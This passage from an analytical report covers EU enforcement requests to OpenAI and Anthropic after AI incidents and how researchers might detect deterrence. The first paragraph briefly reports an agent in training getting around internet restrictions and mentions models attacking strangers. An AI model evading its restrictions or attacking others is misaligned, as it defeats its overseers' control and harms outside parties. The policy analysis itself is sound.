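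OpenAI announced another pause in September, again soon after an incident, when an agent in training got around internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Even a developer that expects no fine can have good reasons to stop its models from attacking strangers, including lawsuits, lost customers and its own engineers' alarm at losing control.

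The clearest direct result of enforcement is that OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions, but their answers don't show that either company became safer. KultureGeek reports that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents. Even if the companies describe real improvements, the Commission will have to work out whether they were made before or after it asked.

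Other developers may be hearing about the requests from their lawyers. Mondaq's briefing advises companies to keep their documents ready for inspection and to expect more requests. Mätzler concludes that the Office now expects companies to have used the past year to prepare. Such advice could lead developers throughout the industry to think detection is more likely, although those giving it also sell compliance help.

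Any effect of enforcement should be easier to isolate among the companies without training-data summaries, because a formal request gives a developer a reason to publish one, while an attack on Hugging Face gives it no particular reason to. If many recipients published a summary soon after August, the requests would be the most likely explanation, but this would show only how companies respond to a direct demand. To find evidence of general deterrence, researchers would have to look for companies that also lacked a summary, received no request, and published one after reading about the others.
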